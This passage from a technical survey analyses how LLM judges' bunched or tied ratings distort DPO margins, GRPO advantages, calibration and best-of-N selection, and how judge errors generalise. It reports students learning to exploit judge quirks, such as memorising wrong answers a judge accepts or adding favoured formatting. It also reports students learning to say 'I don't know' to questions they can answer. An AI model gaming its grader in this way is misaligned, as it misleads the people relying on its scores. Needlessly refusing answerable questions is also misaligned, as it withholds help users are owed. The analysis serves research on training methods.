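A favoured value can hide real differences, as compression does, but it can also exaggerate small ones. Suppose the judge overuses 8, giving it to any answer that deserves at least 7.2 under the rule above. Add two answers to the example. E, with a true quality of 5.2, deserves a 7.1 and gets a 7. F, with a true quality of 5.6, deserves a 7.3 and gets an 8. Their true gap is 0.4, but their rated gap is 1, the same as between A and B. F also ties with D, which is 3.4 points better. A margin loss would push the student hard to separate E from F and would treat F and D as equals.

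On a 0–100 scale, a judge's preference for certain values can make the margin almost useless. Some of the judges described earlier gave nearly all their ratings in multiples of five, so their smallest nonzero gap is usually 5. At the first training step, an offset loss that uses the raw gap gives a pair with a gap of 5 a gradient weight of $\sigma(5)=0.993$, and a pair with a gap of 30 a weight of 1.000. The loss hardly distinguishes the two until the student's own gap has grown to several points, so a developer who widens the rating scale has to shrink the margin to compensate.

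Filters have a related problem when many answers share a score. Suppose a judge gives an 8 to 60% of answers and a 9 or 10 to another 10%. A cut-off of 8 keeps 70% of the data and a cut-off of 9 keeps 10%, so no cut-off keeps just the best 30%. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 8 keeps C, D and F but rejects E, which is almost as good as F.

A small change in the judge's ratings can have the same effect as moving the cut-off, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when its prompt contained an old score. A developer who needs a dataset of a certain size can sample randomly from the tied answers or rank them by expected score.

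Cut-offs on the gap behave similarly. Kim and colleagues filtered the pairs in UltraFeedback by the difference between GPT-4's ratings, then trained Gemma-7B on the remaining pairs with plain DPO. GPT-4 also graded the resulting students on MT-Bench, from 1 to 10:

| Pairs kept | Share of data | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7.40 |
| Gap above 0 | 94% | 6.93 |
| Gap above 1 | 58% | 7.03 |
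| Gap above 2 | 35% | 7.07 |

Raising the required rating gap from "above 0" to "above 1" removed more than a third of the dataset. The score fell by 0.47 after the 6% of pairs with equal ratings were dropped, then recovered slightly as far more data was removed. Dropping the ties should have helped, or at least done no harm, because their winners are arbitrary. Differences between training runs or in the grading are a more likely cause of the fall.

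### What students trained with margins did

The same doubt applies to MMPO's own results with GPT-4's ratings. On MT-Bench, MMPO scored higher than plain DPO on Gemma-7B (7.53 vs. 7.40), Llama 3 8B (7.58 vs. 7.41), and Gemma-2B (6.10 vs. 6.09), but these gains are all smaller than the unexplained drop of 0.47. The evidence is somewhat stronger on RewardBench, where the trained students had to pick the better of two answers. MMPO's average there was 2.6 points higher than DPO's for Gemma-7B and 2.9 points higher for Gemma-2B.

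Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, training Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with six random seeds. All the students below learned from the same source of preferences, but their losses differed in how they used the strength of each preference. UltraRM, a reward model, compared each student's answers with those of a student trained with plain DPO. AlpacaEval compared the answers with a fixed set of reference answers and corrected for length.

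| Loss | Win rate over plain DPO (UltraRM) | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 11.7% |
| Constant margin of 1 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin equal to the rating gap | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Plain DPO loss multiplied by the gap | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Margin from comparing preferences | 62.4% | 14.2% |

UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback, so it probably shares some of the quirks of the ratings that supplied the margins. Its choices matched GPT-4.1-mini's only 69% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the advantage of using rating gaps over plain DPO is within the margin of error.

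The method in the last row of the table uses the order of the score gaps and ignores their size. An annotator says which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, and the student's current gap on the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. In this experiment, Chittepu and colleagues derived the order from UltraFeedback's ratings and then discarded the numbers. The student did at least as well without them, which suggests that the exact spacing of the ratings added little. However, the method also shows the student strong preferences more often and limits how large a margin can become, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the numbers.

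An order derived from compressed ratings would still contain errors. In the worked example, it would rank A–B as a stronger preference than C–D, although the true gaps are equal. Asking a model to compare the preferences directly avoids the rating scale. Chittepu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini on 5,000 preferences. The student's win rate over plain DPO was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for margins from the ratings.

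Amini and colleagues used scores from a sentiment classifier to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They varied $\beta$ and used three sizes of dataset. The offset loss produced between 66% and 100% of the students with the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and drift from the starting model. The offset was the logarithm of the score gap, $m=\log g$, which makes the push at the first step $g/(1+g)$. A gap of 1 therefore gets a push of 0.50, the same as in plain DPO. Under the scoring rule, two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, which gives a push of 0.33 or less. Reviews with opposite sentiments got between 0.50 and 0.67. The gain may therefore come as much from weakening the push on close pairs as from strengthening it on clear ones.

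The results were weaker when the margins came from human ratings of Reddit summaries. In a test on only 100 prompts, summaries from the student trained with the offset won 48% to 62% of direct comparisons with those from the plain DPO student, across five temperatures.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, reran several of these methods on HelpSteer3, where people had marked the strength of each preference as 1, 2 or 3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with one random seed and had a reward model compare the answers with plain DPO's on 800 prompts. A margin equal to the strength label won 54.8% of comparisons, and the offset loss won 52.8%. MMPO won 45.8%, significantly less than half. SimPO, which gives every pair the same margin and also corrects for length, won 58.9% without using the strength labels.

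MMPO's value of $\gamma$ may explain part of its result. Of the four values tested on a development set, the largest, 2.2, worked best. It turns the three strengths into labels of 90%, 99% and almost 100%. These are close to plain DPO's labels of 100%, so they contain little information about strength.

None of these experiments trained students on the same answers with both compressed and uncompressed ratings, so the harm described for answers A to D is derived only from the loss formulas. The closest comparison is Chittepu and colleagues' test of rating-gap margins against a constant margin, which treats every gap as the same size. Ignoring the sizes lowered the win rate by about 6 points as measured by UltraRM, and by little or nothing on AlpacaEval. Uneven compression could do more harm, because it gives the loss wrong sizes instead of none.

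### Are the levels equally spaced?

Assigning margins of 1, 2 and 3 to the three strength labels assumes that the labels are evenly spaced. Khorasani and colleagues make this assumption by default and say so. To check how informative the labels are, they set aside one annotator for each pair of answers in HelpSteer3 and kept the cases where all the others agreed on the winner. The annotator they had set aside chose the same winner 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was low, and 100% of the time when it was medium or high.

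Stronger labels are more reliable, but when two groups both reach 100%, the test can't show how far apart they are. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that it does not establish equal spacing. The same problem is probably worse for a judge's ratings, which have more levels, some of which the judge is known to favour.

Their main proposal adjusts for something else, the fact that preferences are less certain on some prompts than on others. A small network estimates a scale $q$ for each prompt, between ½ and 2, and the loss becomes

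$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-\tau k}{q}\right)$$

where $k$ is the strength label and $\tau$ sets the size of one step. A large $q$ makes the loss less sensitive to whether the student meets the margin, but the margin itself stays at $\tau k$. The spacing of the levels therefore stays as it was.

With a length correction, this method won 65.3% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the same method with $q$ fixed at 1 won 56.6%. Much of the gain therefore came from the prompt scale and isn't evidence for equal steps. On a smaller dataset, the version without the length correction had win rates of 54.5%, 60.3% and 54.2% with $\tau$ set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with uncertainty of about 6 points either way. Changing $\tau$ changes the overall size of the steps, so this doesn't test their relative sizes either.

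An older statistical approach, which Khorasani and colleagues describe but don't use for training, does let the levels have unequal widths. It assumes that an annotator perceives the true gap plus some random noise and reports a level according to where the result falls between a series of cutpoints. Suppose level 1 covers perceived gaps from 0 to 1, level 2 from 1 to 4, and level 3 everything above 4. With a true gap of 2 and standard logistic noise, the probability of level 2 is

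$$\sigma(4-2)-\sigma(1-2)=0.88-0.27=0.61$$

Level 1 has a probability of 15% and level 3 has 12%. In the remaining 12% of cases, the annotator prefers the worse answer. Estimating the cutpoints from many labels would give an overused level a wide interval, so the model would stop treating it as one equal step. The model still couldn't tell apart two answers in the same interval.

### Calibrating the ratings to human scores

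The obvious reply to uneven compression is to measure it and reverse it. Developers can collect human scores for a sample of answers, called anchors, and fit a function that turns the judge's ratings into human ones. Three common functions give different results in the worked example, using A to D as anchors and their true qualities as the human scores:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
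| Judge's rating | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Straight line through the first three | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Isotonic regression | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Quantile matching | 3 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Adjusting the ratings with a straight line shifts and stretches them. The shift cancels out of every gap, and the stretch has the same effect as changing $\eta$, so for a margin loss the adjustment only helps the developer choose that coefficient. The adjustment is more useful for putting several judges on one scale. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) fitted such lines with 32 human-scored conversations. The average distance between the judges' score distributions and the human one fell from about 0.70 to 0.41 points on a 0–10 scale.

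Isotonic regression can correct uneven steps. It finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. In simple cases, it replaces each rating with the average human score of the anchors that received it. The rating of 8 stays at 8, the average of 7 and 9, so the B–C gap is one point too large and the B–D gap is one point too small.

Quantile matching ignores which human score belongs to which answer and aligns the two distributions:

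$$\text{calibrated score}=F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(s)\big)$$

$F_J(s)$ is the share of the judge's ratings at or below $s$, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the human score that has the same share of human scores at or below it. Half the judge's ratings are 7 or lower, and half the human scores are 5 or lower, so a 7 becomes a 5. All the judge's ratings are 8 or lower, and all the human scores are 9 or lower, so an 8 becomes a 9. This mapping gets the B–D gap right but makes the B–C gap twice as large as it should be.

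Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 calibration methods on four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and five collections with five-point human ratings. Fourteen methods significantly reduced the error, and quantile matching ranked best overall. The typical rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration. This is unavoidable for the three functions above, because they never decrease. They can correct the spacing between levels, but they can't reverse the order of two answers or separate answers that received the same rating.

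Like the reweighting method described earlier, all three functions need human scores, and they need more anchors when the judge's ratings are compressed. If a judge gives 80% of its ratings on a five-point scale to two levels, a random sample of 32 anchors will include about six from the other three levels combined. A developer can choose anchors to cover the rare ratings, but this works better with isotonic regression than with quantile matching, which needs anchors that represent the whole population.

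Using one calibration function for all prompts also assumes that the judge compresses scores equally for every kind of prompt. If it doesn't, the calibrated gaps will be wrong even when the overall distribution matches the human one perfectly. Calibration replaces the judge's spacing with the annotators', which may be uneven too. The difference in quality between a human score of 3 and a 4 need not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5.

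Breaking the ties requires information beyond the single rating. Subasic and colleagues describe a version of quantile matching that calibrates each rating the judge might have given, then averages the results, weighted by probability. The same averaging works with the isotonic values above. Suppose the judge puts 20% on 7 and 80% on 8 for answer C, and 5% on 7 and 95% on 8 for answer D. Calibration changes 7 to 5 and leaves 8 unchanged, so C gets 7.4 and D gets 7.85. The order is now right, but the gap of 0.45 is less than a quarter of the true gap of 2.

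## What happens in reinforcement learning when scores tie or bunch together?

GRPO compares the answers within a group, so it needs the judge to give them different scores. If the judge gives every answer the same rating, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt. If all but one of the answers tie, dividing by the standard deviation turns even a small difference in the remaining score into a very strong signal.

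### One point counts as much as seven

Suppose a student writes eight answers, and the judge gives seven of them an 8 and the last one a 7. The mean is 7.875 and the population standard deviation is 0.33. The table compares this group with one where the judge gave the odd answer a 1:

| Ratings | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 8s | all 0 | all 0 |
| Seven 8s and a 7 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.13 and −0.88 |
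| Seven 8s and a 1 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.88 and −6.13 |

Suppose one answer in a group of $G$ scores lower than the rest, which all tie. After division by the group's standard deviation, the low answer's advantage is always $-\sqrt{G-1}$ and each of the others gets $1/\sqrt{G-1}$. The student therefore gets the same push away from an answer one point worse as from an answer seven points worse. The push is stronger in larger groups, and with 32 answers the low one gets −5.57.

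A judge that favours one value can, by chance, give a single answer in a group a different score from the rest. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and each has a 90% chance of getting an 8 and a 10% chance of getting a 7. All eight tie in 43% of groups. In another 38%, exactly one answer gets a 7 and receives the full −2.65 advantage. If the 7 falls on a random answer, these updates cancel out over many groups, so they slow learning without teaching the student a habit. But if the judge gives 7s more often to answers without bullet points, for example, the updates don't cancel out, and the student learns to add bullet points.

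If the judge supplies only part of the reward and gives every answer the same score, that score shifts all the rewards equally. The shift cancels, so only the rest of the reward affects the student.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to write plans for programming problems, which a frozen model then turned into code. Half of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was the plan's quality score, from 0 to 1, multiplied by how much the plan raised the frozen model's success rate compared with having no plan.

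When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was prompted for the quality score, 573 of 600 logged scores were exactly 1. Multiplying the rise in success rate by 1 leaves it unchanged. The success rate without a plan is the same for every plan in a group, so it cancels out, and the student learns almost entirely from whether the code works.

The test results fit this account. The system solved about 51.5% of the coding problems when the judge supplied the quality score, compared with 52.3% when the reward depended only on correctness. It solved 54.9% when the quality score came from a reward model that Han and colleagues had trained to tell good plans from deliberately damaged ones for the same problem. The judge had the same rubric, so the rubric alone wasn't enough to make its scores useful.

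### Dividing by the standard deviation when scores are noisy

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why the division can do harm. They write an answer's reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is its true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards in a group is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$, and the division scales that total to 1 in every group. Noise accounts for this share of it:

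$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}$$

Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.3. In a group whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up 8% of the variance. In a group of similar answers, where the true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.1, it makes up 90%. Standardized GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives both groups the same influence. Without that division, the second group's advantages would still be mostly noise, but they would be only about 30% as large as the first group's.

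Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts with eight answers each. The rewards came from Athene-RM-8B, a reward model that gives finely graded scores.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing win rate | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
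| NoveltyBench, number of distinct answers | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Removing the division improved both quality and diversity, but the diversity gain was small compared with the loss from training. The diversity gain was much larger when the researchers multiplied each reward by a measure of how different the answer was from the rest of its group. With this weighting, removing the division raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 51.6% to 55.2%, while the Arena-Hard result changed by less than its margin of error.

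On mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, removing the division made little difference. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of noise in these rewards. A judge's whole-number ratings take few values, like the mathematics rewards, but are noisy, like the reward model's scores, so the experiment is indirect evidence about judges. Removing the division also changes the size of the advantages relative to any penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may explain part of the gain.

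### True or false, or a rating out of ten

If ties waste prompts, a judge with a finer scale should train better students. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using rubrics for medical and scientific questions. The judge marked each criterion true or false in one setup and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other, and a weighted sum became the GRPO reward. The students, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers per question, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained students on two test sets in each field.

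When judges gave true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of the answer pairs in a group tied, depending on the student, judge and field. All eight answers tied in 3% to 8% of groups. These figures are fairly low because a sum over several criteria can take many values. Using ratings instead reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of fully tied groups in seven.

Students trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, but the result depended heavily on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, and the average gain was 1.1 points out of 100. With Qwen2.5-3B, they scored higher in only three of eight, and the average gain was 0.4 points. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the 16 comparisons come from only eight pairs of training set-ups, each tested twice.

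Ratings reduced ties with both judges, so fewer ties can't be the whole explanation. A finer scale lets a judge separate answers it would otherwise have treated as equal, but this helps only if the judge puts them in the right order. The weaker judge probably ordered them correctly less often.

Ratings did not consistently make the judgments more accurate, however. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With ratings, accuracy rose in three of four settings for Qwen2.5-3B and fell in all four for GPT-OSS-20B, the judge whose students benefited most. The accuracy figures for ratings and true/false verdicts are not quite comparable, because a rating one point off still counts as 90% correct, while a wrong true/false verdict counts as 0%. This partial credit may also explain why ratings looked more stable across repeated calls in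 seven of eight settings.

One result from the same study suggests that ties can be less harmful than they look. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing an explanation, the share of tied pairs rose from 35% to 69%, and the share of fully tied groups rose from 6% to 39%. The trained students' scores hardly changed, from 0.261 to 0.262 on one test and from 0.321 to 0.323 on the other. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run. Still, losing a third of the groups apparently did not hurt the student, perhaps because the differences in those groups had been mostly noise.

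### When the best answers tie

Choosing the best of several answers, known as best-of-N selection, depends on the same comparisons within a prompt and is cheaper to test than training. Landesberg had GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, then measured how much of the possible improvement its choices captured:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's pick}-\text{quality of a random pick}}{\text{quality of the best answer}-\text{quality of a random pick}}$$

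Recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in its ratings came from differences between prompts, which GRPO subtracts. GPT-5 used only about 20 values, and 67% of the pairs tied.

When there were only two answers to choose from, asking for a direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% across 7,000 pairs. About 500 of these pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both recovery figures. GPT-5 could detect differences between many of the answers it had rated as tied. When it directly compared the 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

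The benefit is less certain for larger groups. On prompts with comparisons for some of the pairs among four answers, Landesberg raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3% by combining those comparisons. But in a smaller test that compared every pair, pairwise judging did worse than ratings and used more than twice as many tokens. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

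The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle in GRPO, where a group of eight answers has 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues' method compares each answer with one reference answer in both orders, so it needs only 16 comparisons. But it allows just three rewards (0, ½ and 1), so at least three of the eight answers must share a reward.

Rating each answer several times and averaging is another way to break ties. In a test on 500 prompts, five ratings per answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. The share of prompts where the judge picked the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging broke most of those ties little better than a random choice would. This does no harm in best-of-N selection, where the alternative is to choose at random, but standardized GRPO would turn the tiny differences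 between averages into full-sized advantages.

Recalibrating the ratings with a non-decreasing function can't break ties. When Landesberg tried it on five judges, recovery barely changed, falling 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding answer length to the calibration broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points on average, but it reduced by 3.7 points how often the calibrated scores and the reference agreed on which of two answers was better. Training a student on those scores could also change the length of its answers, since the calibration makes length directly affect the score.

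### Rewards from the judge's probabilities

Reading a judge's probabilities can recover some of the information that a tie hides, as expected scores do for ratings. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *SERPO*, the judge reasons about each criterion and then gives a pass or fail. If the two verdicts have log-probabilities $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$, the score for the criterion is

$$q=\frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T}+e^{\ell_F}}$$

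Suppose one answer passes three criteria with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, and another passes them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90. Pass/fail verdicts give both answers full marks, while averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives them 0.92 and 0.82.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The student's score rose from 32.3 to 49.8 when the judge gave probabilities and to 46.7 when it gave hard verdicts. The researchers attribute the difference to ties. But their method also uses the judge's scores to decide which answers to store as examples and which criteria to keep, so hard verdicts may also have led to worse rubrics. Even with hard verdicts, the student gained more than four fifths as much as it did with probabilities.

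Probabilities almost never tie exactly, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences into large advantages. If seven answers score 0.990 and the eighth scores 0.985, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. With hard verdicts, all eight would have tied and the group would have had no effect. The student benefits only if the 0.005 difference reflects quality. Judges often give probabilities this close to 1 after writing out their reasoning.

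Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, avoid the magnification by leaving out the division. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that returns the probability $p$ that an answer is correct, without writing any text. They average $p$ over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect" and then calibrate it:

$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ once, on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. If the calibration is good, about 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. They used these scores to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and compared them with four alternatives on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems:

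| Source of the reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same base model, also calibrated | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

Training the student with the decision model worked about as well as training it with the answer key. The decision model's 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. The researchers did only one training run per reward, and they work for FuturixAI, which built the decision model.

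The calibration can't break ties here either, but it sets the size of the gaps between scores, and this version of GRPO keeps those gaps. Two answers scored 0.98 and 0.97 produce almost no update, while two scored 0.9 and 0.1 produce a large one. In 57% of the training groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong. If the rewards came from an answer key, these groups would have no influence on training. A judge's probabilities still differ slightly within them, and leaving out the division keeps those differences small. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not run the same reward with the division, so its effect here remains untested.

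The judge's calibration also depends on the problems it scores. On the 1,758 training problems that the student usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with an answer key, which gives 1 and 0.

For these problems, the researchers also asked the judge to find the first wrong step, and gave partial credit for the steps before it. This adds information that neither an answer key nor a single probability contains. To check the judge's choices, they had the untrained student restart 800 failed solutions from just before the flagged step, and again from just after it. The student succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%, so the judge was often finding real errors.

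With partial credit added to the answer key, groups in which every answer was wrong, which made up 42% to 51% of the groups, could also contribute to training. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.7% with partial credit and 75.3% with the answer key alone, a difference well within the noise.

### Stretching scores within a group

Some methods keep the judge's scores and spread them out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the student answers questions about images, and a program checks many of the criteria exactly. When the task is to copy text, for example, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9. The gap between those scores hardly affects the total once the method adds several criteria together.

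Before adding the criteria, Yu and colleagues therefore remap each criterion's scores within the group:

$$\tilde s=\ell+\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\,(u-\ell)$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the group. The new lower limit $\ell$ is 0.5 if every answer reaches a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. The new upper limit $u$ is 1 if at least one answer exceeds the threshold, and 0.5 otherwise, so rescaling can't give any answer full credit when the whole group fails. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.98 become 0.50, 0.94 and 1.

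With only one criterion, the remapping shifts and stretches the scores, which GRPO cancels when it standardizes rewards. With several criteria, the remapping gives a criterion with bunched scores more influence on the total. The complete method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. It also changes how the criteria are checked and combined, so the remapping may account for only part of the gain.

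The remapping can protect information already in the scores, but it adds none. A count of copying mistakes is exact, so a small difference between two scores is real and worth enlarging. A judge's ratings are less reliable. If a judge rating a criterion from 0 to 10 mistakenly gave one answer an 8 instead of a 9, the remapping would widen the gap from 0.1 to 0.5. Yu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their judge can give only 0, ½ or 1 on the criteria it scores, and with a threshold of ½ the formula leaves those values unchanged.

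## Which of a judge's errors carry over to new questions?

A judge scores only the training answers, so its mistakes affect new questions only if the student generalizes from them. In the experiments so far, mistakes about individual answers mostly affected only the questions where the judge made them. Mistakes tied to a recognizable feature, such as a question's topic or an answer's style, carried over to new questions and sometimes grew.

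### Learning when to say "I don't know"

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Their 814 runs used GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In each run, they trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

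Most of the graders were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. They saw the question and the answer but no answer key, and had to say whether the answer was correct by replying "Yes" or "No". The researchers accepted the answer if the grader's probability of "Yes" exceeded a threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 proved too lenient. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted about half of the untrained Llama's wrong answers, and the trained student almost never said "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore also raised the threshold until each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained student's answers. For the Qwen judge and Llama student, the stricter threshold was 0.98. When asked for the capital of the Roman Republic, the student would get no reward for answering "Rome" under this threshold, because the judge gave that answer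 a probability of only 0.96.

A grader this strict must reject many right answers, even if it never accepts a wrong one. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it rejects at least $1-A/\rho$ of the right ones. Llama was right 83% of the time and the judge accepted 37% of its answers, so the judge had to reject at least 55% of the right ones. It rejected 56%. The threshold therefore accounts for nearly all of these rejections, and the judge's own tendencies mainly determine which right answers it rejects.

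A small change in the judge's probability can reverse the update. Suppose the student writes "Rome" seven times and "I don't know" once. If the judge accepts "Rome", the rewards are seven 1s and a 0.5, and "I don't know" gets an advantage of −2.65. If the judge rejects "Rome", the seven 1s become 0s and the advantage becomes +2.65.

### Mistakes about single answers

On training questions, each judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The student had learned wrong answers that its judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

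A test with an artificial grader confirmed that the student was memorizing. The grader accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, so there was no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the student's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, as expected by chance.

Correct judgments about single answers carried over little better. Yue and Vance trained students with an answer key, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, and with a judge that could see the reference answer. They compared each student with the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers to every question and abstained as often as the student did, on the questions where the fewest answers agreed. On a scale where a right answer earns 100 points and "I don't know" earns 50, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained model. Those trained with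 Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above it, but these two differences could be due to chance.

These three groups corrected about one more answer per hundred new questions than students whose grader had no outside knowledge. A reward can only favour answers the student already produces, and the student has no access to the grader on new questions. The student can still learn to abstain when its own confidence is low, which training with nearly any reasonable grader teaches it.

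The penalty for drifting also helps limit the damage. Without it, two Llama students trained with a lenient judge answered 38.6% of new questions correctly, down from 74.9% before training.

### How twelve answers cost a category

Seventeen of the 750 PopQA training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered twelve of them correctly. At the strict threshold, the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those twelve answers. To measure the effect of these rejections, Yue and Vance wrote a separate list of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all the present-day ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former states and 1% of the present-day ones.

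With three other judges at equally strict cuts, Llama students refused 89% to 94% of the questions about former-state capitals. Qwen students refused 53% to 82% across the four judges. Strictness alone explains part of this. When an answer key with random rejections made students abstain equally often, Llama students refused 50% of these questions and Qwen students refused 19%.

The researchers then tested causation by removing the live judge. They used a fixed list of verdicts copied from the Mistral judge and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers:

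| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Known former-state capitals Llama refused | Known former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections differed widely, at 9% and 54%. But for both students, every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than every run with none rejected.

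The result was even clearer in a more lenient version of the test, where the grader accepted about as many answers as the answer key would. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve training answers and 90% when it rejected them. Its overall abstention rate does not show this loss, since it was 8% in the first case and 6% in the second.

Which questions a student stops answering depends on the judge's verdicts on similar questions. When the fixed list of rejections covered whole categories of other questions but no capitals, students refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals. When the same number of rejections was spread at random, including over many capitals of both kinds, Llama lost 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones.

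Llama also distinguished former states from present-day ones more sharply than its judges did. Of the capitals that Llama knew, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones. Depending on which of the four judges was used, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted. The Qwen student usually refused a smaller share than its judge rejected, but it still refused 31% to 58% of the answers its judge would have accepted.

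The students could still name most of the former-state capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, Llama gave the right answer for 95% of these capitals and Qwen for 90%.

The strict judges' errors also carried over to new questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama students trained with these judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the untrained model reliably got right, compared with 42% for students trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

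Because so little of a grader's knowledge carried over, Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge. If at least 20 of the untrained student's 32 samples agreed on an answer, that answer was treated as correct. Otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Over six combinations of student and dataset, students trained this way scored on average 0.2 points lower than those trained with the real answer key, and they refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The gap was 3.4 points for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the student was often confidently wrong. A developer therefore needs some labelled questions to choose how many samples must agree.

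### The form of an answer

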